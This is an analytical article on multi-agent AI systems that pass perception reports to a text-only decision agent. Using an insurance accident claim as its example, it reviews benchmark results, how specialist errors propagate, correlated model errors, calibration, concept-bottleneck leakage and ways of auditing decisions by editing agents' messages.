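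On MMMU's small development set, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.29 percent as a text-only reasoner in SeeingEye and 46.77 percent as the multimodal model inside OpenManus. The model scored higher without the image than with it, but the software around it also differed. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the set's 150 questions, so the two runs may not have covered the same questions.

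### Several kinds of input at once

Benchmarks for mixed inputs like the accident file's photos, video, sound and documents are newer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its master, Agent-Omni scored 60.03 percent on Daily-Omni, which tests whether a model can align sound and picture in time. Qwen2.5 Omni, the best native model in the comparison, scored 53.72. Agent-Omni also scored higher on OmniBench (49.56 to 45.18) but lower on OmniInstruct (77.50 to 81.06). Another table in the paper gives Agent-Omni lower scores on the three benchmarks with the default three rounds (58.73, 46.23 and 74.88, respectively).

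*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the baseline in *Agent-Omni*. It reports Daily-Omni scores of 62.07 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 56.22 percent for the 3-billion version. Both are higher than the native model's score in *Agent-Omni*. The 7-billion version, a single small native model, also scored higher than the whole hierarchy, though the test setups may differ.

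OmniGAIA, a 2026 benchmark, is harder. Its tasks combine text, images, audio and video and often require searching for outside information, as did the festival-and-clock question that Orchestra-o1 answered. Zhang and colleagues report that Orchestra-o1, with GPT-5 as its main agent, scored 72.8 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for Gemini-3-Pro, the best native model they tested. Gemini-3-Pro ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

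Orchestra-o1 leads by over ten points, but the two systems differ in their top-level model, how much work they may do and how they organize it. Orchestra-o1 scored lower in two of the nine subject categories, finance and food, though the categories are small. In food, it answered 15 of 18 questions correctly and the other system answered 16.

Comparisons that hold the model constant are more informative. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same perception and search tools as Orchestra-o1's sub-agents but had it work as a single ReAct agent, and it scored 53.9 percent. AOrchestra, an earlier orchestration system, scored 40.0 percent with GPT-5. Orchestra-o1 with GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than AOrchestra, a larger gap than its 10-point lead over Gemini-3-Pro. These results support the researchers' claim that their way of dividing tasks works well. They don't show that withholding the recordings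 from the main agent helps, because the researchers didn't test a version of Orchestra-o1 that gave GPT-5 the recordings directly and left everything else the same.

The results with open models are similar. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 12.5 percent as a single agent with tools and 26.3 percent as Orchestra-o1's main agent, before any special training. Training it to make better decisions added only 3.7 points, to reach 30.0. The best open native model, OmniAtlas with 30 billion parameters, scored 20.8. However, the "8B" in the trained version's name refers only to the main agent. A fair comparison of size would also have to include the other models that run the sub-agents and the tools for analyzing images, audio and video.

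Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that orchestration can be better than a native model. Let E₁ to E_R be the reports on R modalities, q the question and Y the answer. By the chain rule, the information in the reports is a sum,

I(Y; E₁, …, E_R | q) = Σ I(Y; E_r | q, E₁, …, E_{r−1}),

where each term is what one report adds to those before it. The proof assumes that every term is at least as large as the corresponding term for the native model, that at least one is larger, and that the main agent loses nothing when it combines them. The sum is then larger as well. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is almost the same as the assumption. Whether specialists do extract more than a native model, and whether their reports preserve the combinations that matter, is exactly what the experiments have to establish.

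By October 2026, all the commercial models in these comparisons had successors. A newer model can serve as an integrator or a specialist as easily as it can work alone, so this affects both kinds of system. The individual scores are therefore a poor guide to how a system built today would perform, but any new comparison that changes the model and the design together will have the same confounds.

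### Time and cost

The hierarchy's clearest disadvantage in these experiments is speed. On the image tests, Claude alone took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds per question, while Agent-Omni took 4.7 to 5.6, more than three times as long for practically the same accuracy. On video, Claude took under 2 seconds and Agent-Omni took 13 to 21.

Part of the difference comes from reasoning, not the hierarchy. When the researchers prompted Claude to think step by step, its time on MathVision rose to 6.84 seconds, longer than the hierarchy took, and its accuracy rose to 50.26 percent, 5.5 points above the hierarchy's. It also did better than the hierarchy on MMMU and the video test VSI-Bench, but worse on MMMU-Pro and the other two video tests. An insurer with a fixed amount of time per claim should therefore compare a hierarchy with a native model given the same time to think.

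A twenty-second wait is acceptable for an insurance claim but would be far too long for a spoken conversation or a moving robot. Agent-Omni suggests running more steps in parallel, as Orchestra-o1 does. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of model calls to pay for.

SeeingEye cost an average of 1.16 cents per question at the model developer's prices, compared with 1.23 cents for the best of three runs of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. If the second figure covers all three runs, as the comparison implies, a single Qwen run would cost about 0.4 cents, and SeeingEye would cost nearly three times as much. Most of SeeingEye's cost comes from input. Its agents write less than Qwen does, but they reread the growing description and instructions at each step, so their input costs almost three times as much as the input for the three Qwen runs.

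Orchestra-o1 cost about 40 percent less than AOrchestra on OmniGAIA while answering far more tasks correctly. The researchers attribute the lower cost partly to Orchestra-o1 choosing a model for each subtask and sending easy searches to cheap models. Their cost analysis covers only these two systems, so it doesn't show whether Orchestra-o1 is cheaper than Gemini-3-Pro.

### Teaching a native model to reason better

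If the hierarchy's best results come from its strong text reasoner, a native model might gain as much from better reasoning while keeping its access to the recordings. In relevant experiments, Cheng and colleagues first tested nine native models on questions about single facts in real videos and kept the questions that all nine answered correctly. They then wrote new questions that combined those facts across sound and picture. The models' average accuracy was only 64.1 percent on two-step questions and 62.3 percent on three-step questions.

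Even with direct access to the inputs, a native model could hear the witness say "the car on the left", see that the gray car is on the left, and fail to connect the two facts. Cheng and colleagues did not test a hierarchy on these questions, so it is still unknown whether a text-only integrator would combine the same facts more reliably.

They also examined whether training can improve reasoning without disturbing perception. In training, a gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters alters its error fastest. Let g_R be the gradient for reasoning questions and g_P the one for perception questions. They removed from g_R the part that lies along g_P:

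r = g_R − (g_P · g_R / ‖g_P‖²) g_P.

To a first approximation, a small step against r leaves the perception error on the training questions unchanged. On held-out questions, such a step reduced the reasoning error by 6.01 percent, about four fifths of the reduction from the unrestricted step, and changed the perception error by only 0.06 percent. Perception and reasoning are therefore partly separable in this 3-billion-parameter model, at least for small changes to it.

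The main experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on text alone, first on worked examples and then by rewarding correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Its average over nine measures of reasoning about sound and video rose from 39.80 to 49.39. A version trained on audio and video reached 47.37 and took 655 GPU hours, compared with 284 for the version trained on text. Even training on fictional scenarios written entirely by a text-only language model raised the average by 7.70 points.

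The gains are uneven. Two of the nine measures contributed half of the improvement. A larger native model, with 30 billion parameters, received only the first stage of text training. Its average rose by 2.58 points, but only because one subtask improved by almost 27 points; the average of the other eight fell slightly.

Text-only training also made the models worse at perception. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a short final stage of audio-visual training, which used about a tenth of the input of the full audio-visual version. Perception rose above its original level, and the model kept 93.5 percent of its gain in reasoning.

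A hierarchy that beats an ordinary native model may thus lose its lead once someone trains that model to reason better. The relevant comparison for the insurer is between a hierarchy and a native model that reasons equally well, on questions whose answers depend on details in the recordings. Huang and colleagues' MMMU Pro result comes closest for still images, where direct access raised the score by 8.4 points over a single report.

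## How a specialist's mistake reaches the decision

The integrator may notice when a report leaves something out, but a false report leaves no gap to notice. Suppose low sun shines into a traffic signal, making the unlit red lamp look lit and washing out the lit green lamp below it. The video agent reports that the signal facing the gray car is red at second 39. The integrator reasons that the gray car entered the junction at second 39, that a driver who enters on red is at fault, and that the insurer should pay. Each step follows from the one before, but the conclusion is wrong because the signal was green.

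The decision also looks well supported because it cites a color and a time. The caller's remark that the gray car "went straight through" seems to confirm the report of a red signal, but a witness could say the same about a car crossing on green, so the remark's likelihood ratio is close to 1:1.

*Lost in Perception* (2026), which examines how models misread physics and geometry diagrams, describes a similar sequence within single models. A model misidentifies part of the diagram, builds an incorrect explanation on that mistake, and arrives at a wrong value. In a hierarchy, the specialist makes the first error and the integrator makes the other two without seeing the diagram, which could have exposed the mistake.

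More agents between the specialist and the deciding agent can make the specialist's error look more certain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. This can happen when agents leave out hedges. For example, "the upper lamp appears lit, with strong glare" becomes "signal red" in one summary and "the gray car ran a red light" in the next.

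*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces faults through 95 failed runs of agent systems. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In the runs with step counts, the first visible problem appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation and 5 steps after an invented fact, though these medians come from only 10 and 25 runs, respectively. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output that looked like finished work, and 23 ended with no answer.

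### Errors that grow as agents repeat them

In *Visual Multi-Agent System* (September 2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues gave the name *hallucination snowballing* to a process in which one agent states something false about an image and later agents accept it and build on it. Every agent in their experiments was a vision-language model. The researchers connected the agents in a line, in layers, at random or in a dense mesh, with no central agent. One agent drafted an answer, a critic suggested changes, and the next agent revised the draft.

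Yu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when computing its output. Average attention to image tokens, the units into which a model converts an image, fell from 0.165 at the start to 0.099 at the tenth agent turn and 0.063 at the twentieth. Attention to the instructions, which included the earlier agents' descriptions, rose. The main analysis used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions about whether an object was in a picture, but they report the same pattern in six models.

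Some of the fall in attention to the image may be dilution, because the text grows with each turn while the image stays the same size and the attention weights always add up to one. But the answers also got worse. Without the remedy, scores started to decline at about five turns and were below a single agent's by the twentieth.

The remedy passes a small selection of image tokens from each agent to the next and shifts attention towards them. Across eight benchmarks, it raised the average performance of six 7-billion-parameter models by 2.4 to 3.8 percent. It also lowered a snowballing score by 34 to 40 percent. For that score, GPT-5 graded the severity h of each false statement, and the researchers multiplied the grade by a weight that rises with the distance d it traveled, out of a total distance D:

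h / (1 + e^(D/2 − d)).

In one test, the remedy raised accuracy from 91.0 to 93.3. Part of that gain could come from the extra training the remedy required, but the relayed tokens also seem to matter, because removing three quarters of them lowered accuracy to 91.7.

All of these agents could see the image, so the study does not directly test an integrator that cannot. It does show that models tend to rely on earlier agents' text even when they could check it. An integrator in the strict design can't check the text at all. However, it is usually one or two handoffs from the recording rather than twenty, and the study gives no basis for estimating how often errors would survive that shorter route. The integrator also can't use the remedy, because image tokens are a learned encoding that people can't read, and the strict condition bans such encodings.

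Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, tested an arrangement closer to the strict design. Gemini-2.5-Pro watched video from a camera worn by one person and filled in a form about a second person. DeepSeek-v4-Flash then used the form to infer where the second person would think the camera wearer was. Gemini correctly identified which way the second person was facing in only 59.7 percent of cases, so about four forms in ten gave DeepSeek the wrong direction. The system's best score was 50.7 percent, still higher than the 34.4 percent Gemini scored when it answered directly from the video.

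The form encouraged false reports. It allowed four answers for the direction the person was facing, none of them "unclear", so a model that couldn't tell had to guess, and the guess looked the same as an observation. Gemini also had to rate its confidence in this answer from 0 to 1, but Zhou and Kong do not list that rating among the fields passed to the second model.

### A label that erased the evidence

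A specialist's label can also determine what happens to the rest of the evidence. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

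The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

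| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
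| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds. Her successive positions would have shown an object crossing the road, but the software discarded them each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software wrongly predicted her path as if she were traveling along the lane. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. By design, it then delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over.

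This system was not a hierarchy of language models, and it combined its sensors' data before making predictions. The labels were also only one factor in the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

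Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

The insurer's integrator could lose evidence in the same way if the video agent calls the gray car a van in one report and a car in the next, and the integrator treats them as two vehicles. To prevent this, reports could give each object a permanent number and attach its times, positions and label to that number, so that a later report can correct the label.

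### When specialists agree

Two specialists that agree are more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same files. Suppose each is wrong with probability e, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

If the vision and audio agents each err 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5 percent of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

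On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the signal was red, two specialists that are both wrong give the same answer. The independent pair agrees on 82 percent of files, and 1.2 percent of those shared answers are wrong. The correlated pair agrees on 91 percent, and 6.0 percent of its shared answers are wrong. Because the correlated pair disagrees half as often, the insurer would probably trust it more, even though its agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

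An integrator that multiplies likelihood ratios would make the same mistake. If yes and no are equally likely, and errors are equally likely in both directions, a report from one of these specialists gives odds of 9:1 for its answer. The integrator would put the odds at 81:1 after two matching reports, but with a correlation of 0.5, the correct odds are about 15:1.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for models that examine the same picture. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families, or groups of models with similar designs and training. On 20,001 questions about images, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Some of the correlation presumably arises because certain questions are hard for every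 model, but that doesn't make an integrator's vote count more reliable.

A weighted vote of all 17 models scored 86.70 percent, compared with 86.29 for the best single model. On a second benchmark, the vote scored slightly below the best single model. A method that learned from known answers how much weight to give each pattern of agreement beat the weighted vote by 0.6 to 2.5 points across three benchmarks.

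Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer when several are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 71 language models from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Upgrading both specialists may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing their reports.

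When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

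In all these studies, the models worked from the same material. A video agent and an audio agent work from different recordings, so their errors may be less correlated, but they can still have a common cause. Heavy rain, for example, blurs the picture and masks the sound. The integrator's questions can also cause errors in both reports. If it asks both agents what happened when the gray car ran the red light, both may assume in their answers that the light was red.

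### Stated confidence

A specialist could warn the integrator by stating how likely its report is to be true. This works only if the stated confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of the reports marked 90 percent are correct. The insurer can test this on past files with known answers. If only 75 percent of the reports marked 90 percent are correct, the software can replace 90 with 75 before the integrator reads the report.

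An agent can pass an overall calibration test and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose the video agent gives every report a confidence of 90 percent. It is right about the signal in 98 percent of clear files and 50 percent of files with glare, and one file in six has glare. Its average accuracy is 90 percent, so it passes the test, even though its confidence is far too high for files with glare. The insurer has to test calibration separately for glare, rain and darkness, which takes many more files.

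Even with a useful confidence figure, some errors will be reported confidently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and the agent marks 200 reports as doubtful, including 70 of the wrong ones. If people review those 200, the other 800 still contain 30 errors. That is just under 4 percent, down from 10 percent, but nothing in the reports shows which ones are wrong.

A second opinion may not reveal a specialist's mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It measures a model's confidence by how consistent its answers are over repeated runs. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was high for both, at about 0.85 and 0.78 in one comparison. All four models in the comparison were wrong on six of the questions, but the sample is small and the overlap was not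 statistically significant.

Designers can also let a specialist decline to answer. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) describes VISTA, in which a text-only reasoner may query a vision model only for simple visual facts. If a question requires causal reasoning, outside knowledge or several inferences, the vision model must reply that it cannot answer, and the reasoner must send a simpler question. Like the ban on conclusions for SeeingEye's translator, this rule stops a specialist from presenting an inference as an observation. It doesn't prevent errors about simple visual facts, such as which lamp is lit when the sun makes the wrong one look lit.

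### Cross-checks between recordings

Sound and picture can be checked against each other when both contain traces of the same event. The bang on the dash-cam's soundtrack should coincide with the moment the cars touch, and a long screech of tires should go with a car that slows sharply. The color of a traffic light may decide the claim, but the soundtrack usually can't confirm it unless the junction has an audible signal for blind pedestrians.

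Adding a second modality doesn't guarantee a better report. When Zhou and Kong gave Gemini the soundtrack as well as the video, its accuracy on the direction the person was facing fell from 59.7 to 50.9 percent. Adding audio evidence to the full system changed its accuracy by no more than 1.4 points in either direction, depending on who could see whom. A cross-check keeps the two reports separate until something compares them. In Zhou and Kong's first stage, however, one model processed both recordings together and gave a single answer that didn't show any conflict between them.

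The comparison also has to affect what happens next. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 90 percent of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, contained contradicting evidence that the agents did not use. The system detected a problem in 41 percent of its runs because the orchestrator keeps a ledger that flags loops, but it did not respond effectively. The insurer would do better to make some comparisons in ordinary software. For example, the software could send the file to a person if the two agents place the impact more than half a second apart, whatever the integrator concludes.

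If the video and audio reports give different times for the impact, the deciding agent can't tell from the mismatch which report is wrong. Matching times don't confirm the rest of either report, since the video agent can time the impact correctly and still misread the signal.

### A second specialist

*AgentAsk* (2025) recommends checking a doubtful value at the handoff, before other agents build on it. The easiest check is to ask the same specialist again. In *Be My Eyes*, by Huang and colleagues, the reasoner asks the perceiver that wrote the first description to clarify it. This may correct a careless description, but if the perceiver misread the lamp because of the glare, it will probably misread it again.

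*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. Fifteen small models estimated quantities like those in order-of-magnitude puzzles. On the main set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. Extreme quantities probably inflate both figures.

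A different model is therefore the better choice, but choosing one from another family helps less than one might expect. The table applies Bugaud's correlations to two specialists that each answer a yes-or-no question wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Second specialist | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the first specialist's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
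| From a different family | 0.53 | 5.8% | 42% |
| From the same family | 0.67 | 7.0% | 30% |

The correlations come from everyday photos on which most of the models had higher error rates, so the results are only a rough guide to dash-cam footage. The 15 small models also showed no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. A second vision model from another family may catch between a third and a half of the false reports, which is useful but far below the 90 percent it would catch if the two models' errors were independent.

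Using the second model to grade the first model's report does not avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models' work and found that it overrated models weaker than itself, because it counted the errors they shared with it as correct.

A check that works very differently from the specialist may be less likely to make the same mistake. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Volvo and Uber had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting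 commands. They solved both problems after the crash.

The insurer might not need a second model to check the signal. The city may have a log of when the lights changed, and glare can't affect that. The insurer would still have to match the log's clock to the dash-cam's and decide in advance what to do if the log and the video agent disagree.

### Spot checks against the recording

The remaining option is to go back to the raw input. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (2025) presents a system in which a perception agent passes measurements to a reasoning agent. The reasoning agent can inspect the code behind the measurements for faulty logic, but a wrong number is hard to detect without outside validation. For future research, the paper proposes a verification agent that would draw the measured boxes on the original image and check, for example, that a box contains the black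 table.

In the accident claim, a verifier could mark the lamp that the video agent read and check that it belongs to the signal facing the gray car. This fits the strict design if the verifier sends the integrator only its finding. But if the verifier is another vision model, it is a second specialist whose errors are correlated with the video agent's. A person is more likely to recognize sunlight on an unlit lamp, and needs to see only a few seconds of video around second 39.

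People cannot watch every clip, so the insurer has to choose which ones they check. To help it choose, the software can reverse a single report, from red to green, and run the integrator again. If the decision changes from payment to refusal, it depends on that report, and a person should look at the clip before the insurer acts. The rerun takes little compute because it involves only text.

The insurer also needs to check files at random, including those on which all the specialists agreed. If people review only disagreements, they will never see the errors that the specialists share. With the correlated pair described earlier, 6.0 percent of agreed answers are wrong, and a random check of 50 such files would find at least one error 96 percent of the time. With independent specialists, the chance would be 46 percent. If the sample contained several errors, the insurer would learn that agreement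 is less reliable than it had assumed, but the check would correct only the files that people reviewed.

Random checks measure how often reports are wrong. To measure how often the system catches those errors, the insurer can insert some on purpose, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends for each handoff between agents. It could take 100 settled claims, change the color of the signal in the video agent's report, and count how many claims the system flags or sends to a person. If 70 go through unchallenged, the cross-checks catch fewer than a third of such errors, and the insurer should not let a payment depend on the reported signal color until someone has looked at the video.

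## What the messages show a human reader

An insurer that plants false reports to test its cross-checks must be able to read and rewrite what the specialists send. Advocates consider this one of the design's main advantages. Zhuge and colleagues argue that because the agents question and answer one another in natural language, observers can more easily understand what the system "is thinking", and human experts can join the exchange. *Agent-Omni* describes its intermediate results as "well-documented and easily traceable", because the software stores each question with its answer.

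Neither paper tests its claim on readers. Zhuge and colleagues present theirs as an argument for using language, and the Agent-Omni experiments address four research questions about accuracy, cost, the choice of models and the number of rounds.

A readable report may be false about the recording, and even a true one may not have affected the decision. Suppose the stored trace contains the video agent's report that the signal facing the gray car was red at second 39, followed by the integrator's explanation that the insurer should pay because the gray car entered on red. If sunlight made the unlit red lamp look lit, the report is false, but a reader can't tell that from the text. Now suppose the signal really was red, but the integrator had already based its decision on the claimant's statement and would have decided the same way whatever the video agent reported. The report is then true,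 but the explanation gives the wrong reason for the decision.

Someone reading the trace can tell only whether the report is intelligible. They would have to look at the recording to find out whether the report is true, and change the report and run the integrator again to find out whether the decision depended on it. If a refusal letter cites a signal color, for example, the claimant may go to the trouble of proving the color wrong and still be refused again, because the decision never depended on it.

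### Correcting a named concept

The closest tested analogue is a kind of neural network from 2020. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into values for concepts that people have named in advance. The second part, f, makes its prediction from those values alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In one application, the network takes a knee x-ray x, estimates ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. In another, it picks one of 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color. The part that estimates the concepts corresponds to a specialist, the concept values correspond to a report with fixed fields, and the part that makes the final prediction corresponds to the integrator.

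The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network that graded the x-rays directly. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 percent of birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

A person can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A doctor can also use the method to check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a narrow joint space.

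Corrections did not always help. Koh and colleagues trained both parts of some models jointly, with a weight that set how much the accuracy of the concepts counted. When they set this weight very low for the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The fields kept their names, but their values no longer matched the concepts well enough for a correction to work. Even two models with similar accuracy on both concepts and grades could respond differently to corrections, so an insurer can't tell from accuracy scores whether correcting a report will correct the decision.

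Koh and colleagues also warn against letting the second part see the input directly. If it has the x-ray as well as the concepts, it may infer a bone spur from the picture even after a doctor has deleted it from the list. This is an argument for the strict design, because editing the messages is a less reliable test when the deciding agent also has the image.

### Information that the names do not cover

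A concept bottleneck model often expresses a concept as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for a bone spur. The decimals leave room for information about something else. Researchers call this *leakage*. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the value the network gives and Y the correct answer, leakage about the answer means that

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

The reported value then contains more information about the answer than the concept itself does. A value can also leak information about a different concept.

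*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the network can learn to encode signs of spread in the number it gives for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also alter this hidden information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

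*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the effect on artificial data whose concepts were designed to contain no information about the answer. A network that used decimal values still reached high accuracy. With yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should with uninformative concepts.

However, rounding may not be enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model cannot leak if its concepts are yes-or-no values and its two parts learn separately. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images such as handwritten digits. The two positions are compatible because rounding limits only what each field can carry. Many fields together can still carry a lot, but separate training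 removes the incentive to use them for anything except their stated purpose.

A fixed list of values is therefore only part of the remedy for the insurer, which should also train the video agent on true signal colors and not reward it for the integrator's final decision. Even without that reward, a specialist that knows the claimant's allegation could leak its opinion about fault by reporting "red" when the gray car looks at fault for other reasons. Telling specialists more about the claim would help them notice what is relevant, but it creates this risk.

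Checking the reports for accuracy may not expose the problem, because accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes measuring leakage more directly by training one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the network's values, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer. If the network's values predict the answer better, they contain extra information. The insurer could try this on settled claims. If the video agent's reports about the weather predicted who was at fault better than the actual weather did, they would contain information beyond the weather.

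Most later work has tried to prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. It also discusses a more principled limit, in which training balances preserving a representation's information about a chosen factor against compressing everything else.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are almost never complete. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model designed not to leak identified 47.6 percent of the birds, while one with 500 additional, unlabelled values identified 73.3 percent.

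The second model remained correctable because its training penalized wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. The penalty encourages the network to use the named fields for the named facts and the unlabelled values for the rest. With it, the five inputs with the most weight for each species were nearly the same as in the model that did not leak, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

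Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the concepts are incomplete. That seems true if explaining a prediction means showing why it is correct, but not if it means showing how the model reached it. A model that uses only 22 values will misidentify many birds, but all its answers, including the wrong ones, follow from those values. A birdwatcher would happily give up that complete explanation for 26 points of accuracy, but an insurer that has to state its reasons for a refusal might not.

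### Editing a report and running the system again

The insurer can run the same kind of experiment on agents that communicate in text. It stores all the reports, changes or removes one, runs the integrator again with the others unchanged, and compares the decisions. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, express the value of a message m in a set of messages P as

E[Y(P)] − E[Y(P without m)],

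where Y is 1 if the integrator answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over repeated runs. For a new claim, where nobody knows the right answer, Y could be 1 when the system decides to pay.

In one set of experiments, five agents each proposed a solution to a problem in mathematics or science, and an integrator read all five before writing its own. In one problem about rolling metal, all five answers were wrong. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs when it had every message. It was right in none of 20 runs without one of the messages, which contained a usable formula, but in 19 of 20 without a different one. Because both messages gave wrong answers, a reader who judged them by their final answers would have rated them the same.

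Yang and colleagues picked that example for its clarity. They retested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful to a Gemma model, and 34 passed. The effects in the retest averaged about a third of the original estimates. With a second model, gpt-oss, the evidence that wrong answers could help was much weaker. An auditor who removes each report in turn to find the most influential one should therefore retest that report before relying on the result.

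The insurer also needs to repeat the test because a model can give different answers to the same input. Yang and colleagues used the setting meant to minimize random variation, but two runs on identical messages still disagreed about 2 percent of the time for Gemma and 7 percent for gpt-oss. If the insurer removes the video report once and the decision changes, the change may be due to chance.

Removing a message also shortens what the integrator reads. To separate this effect from that of the content, Yang and colleagues replaced messages with neutral text of the same number of words. Helpful messages raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with removal and by 20.0 points compared with neutral text, so most of the benefit came from their content. The insurer needs a similar precaution, because an integrator may take a missing video report to mean that the junction has no signal. Replacing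 the report with a statement such as "the video has not been examined" would avoid this.

In their experiments, the Gemma integrator's written reasoning repeated distinctive numbers from a message more often when that message was present. The increase was almost the same for helpful messages (12.4 points) and harmful ones (12.5 points). A reader who sees "second 39" in the integrator's explanation can guess that the number came from the video report, but can't tell whether the report improved the decision.

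In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited or hid the messages that one agent sent to another. The receiving agent also had its own evidence, such as the relevant paragraphs of text. They considered 2,667 cases in which the receiver could answer correctly from its evidence alone. Showing it the message turned 297 of those answers (11.1 percent) wrong, and the share reached 32 percent for one combination of model and benchmark. They examined 82 of these changes and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the other agent's wrong answer.

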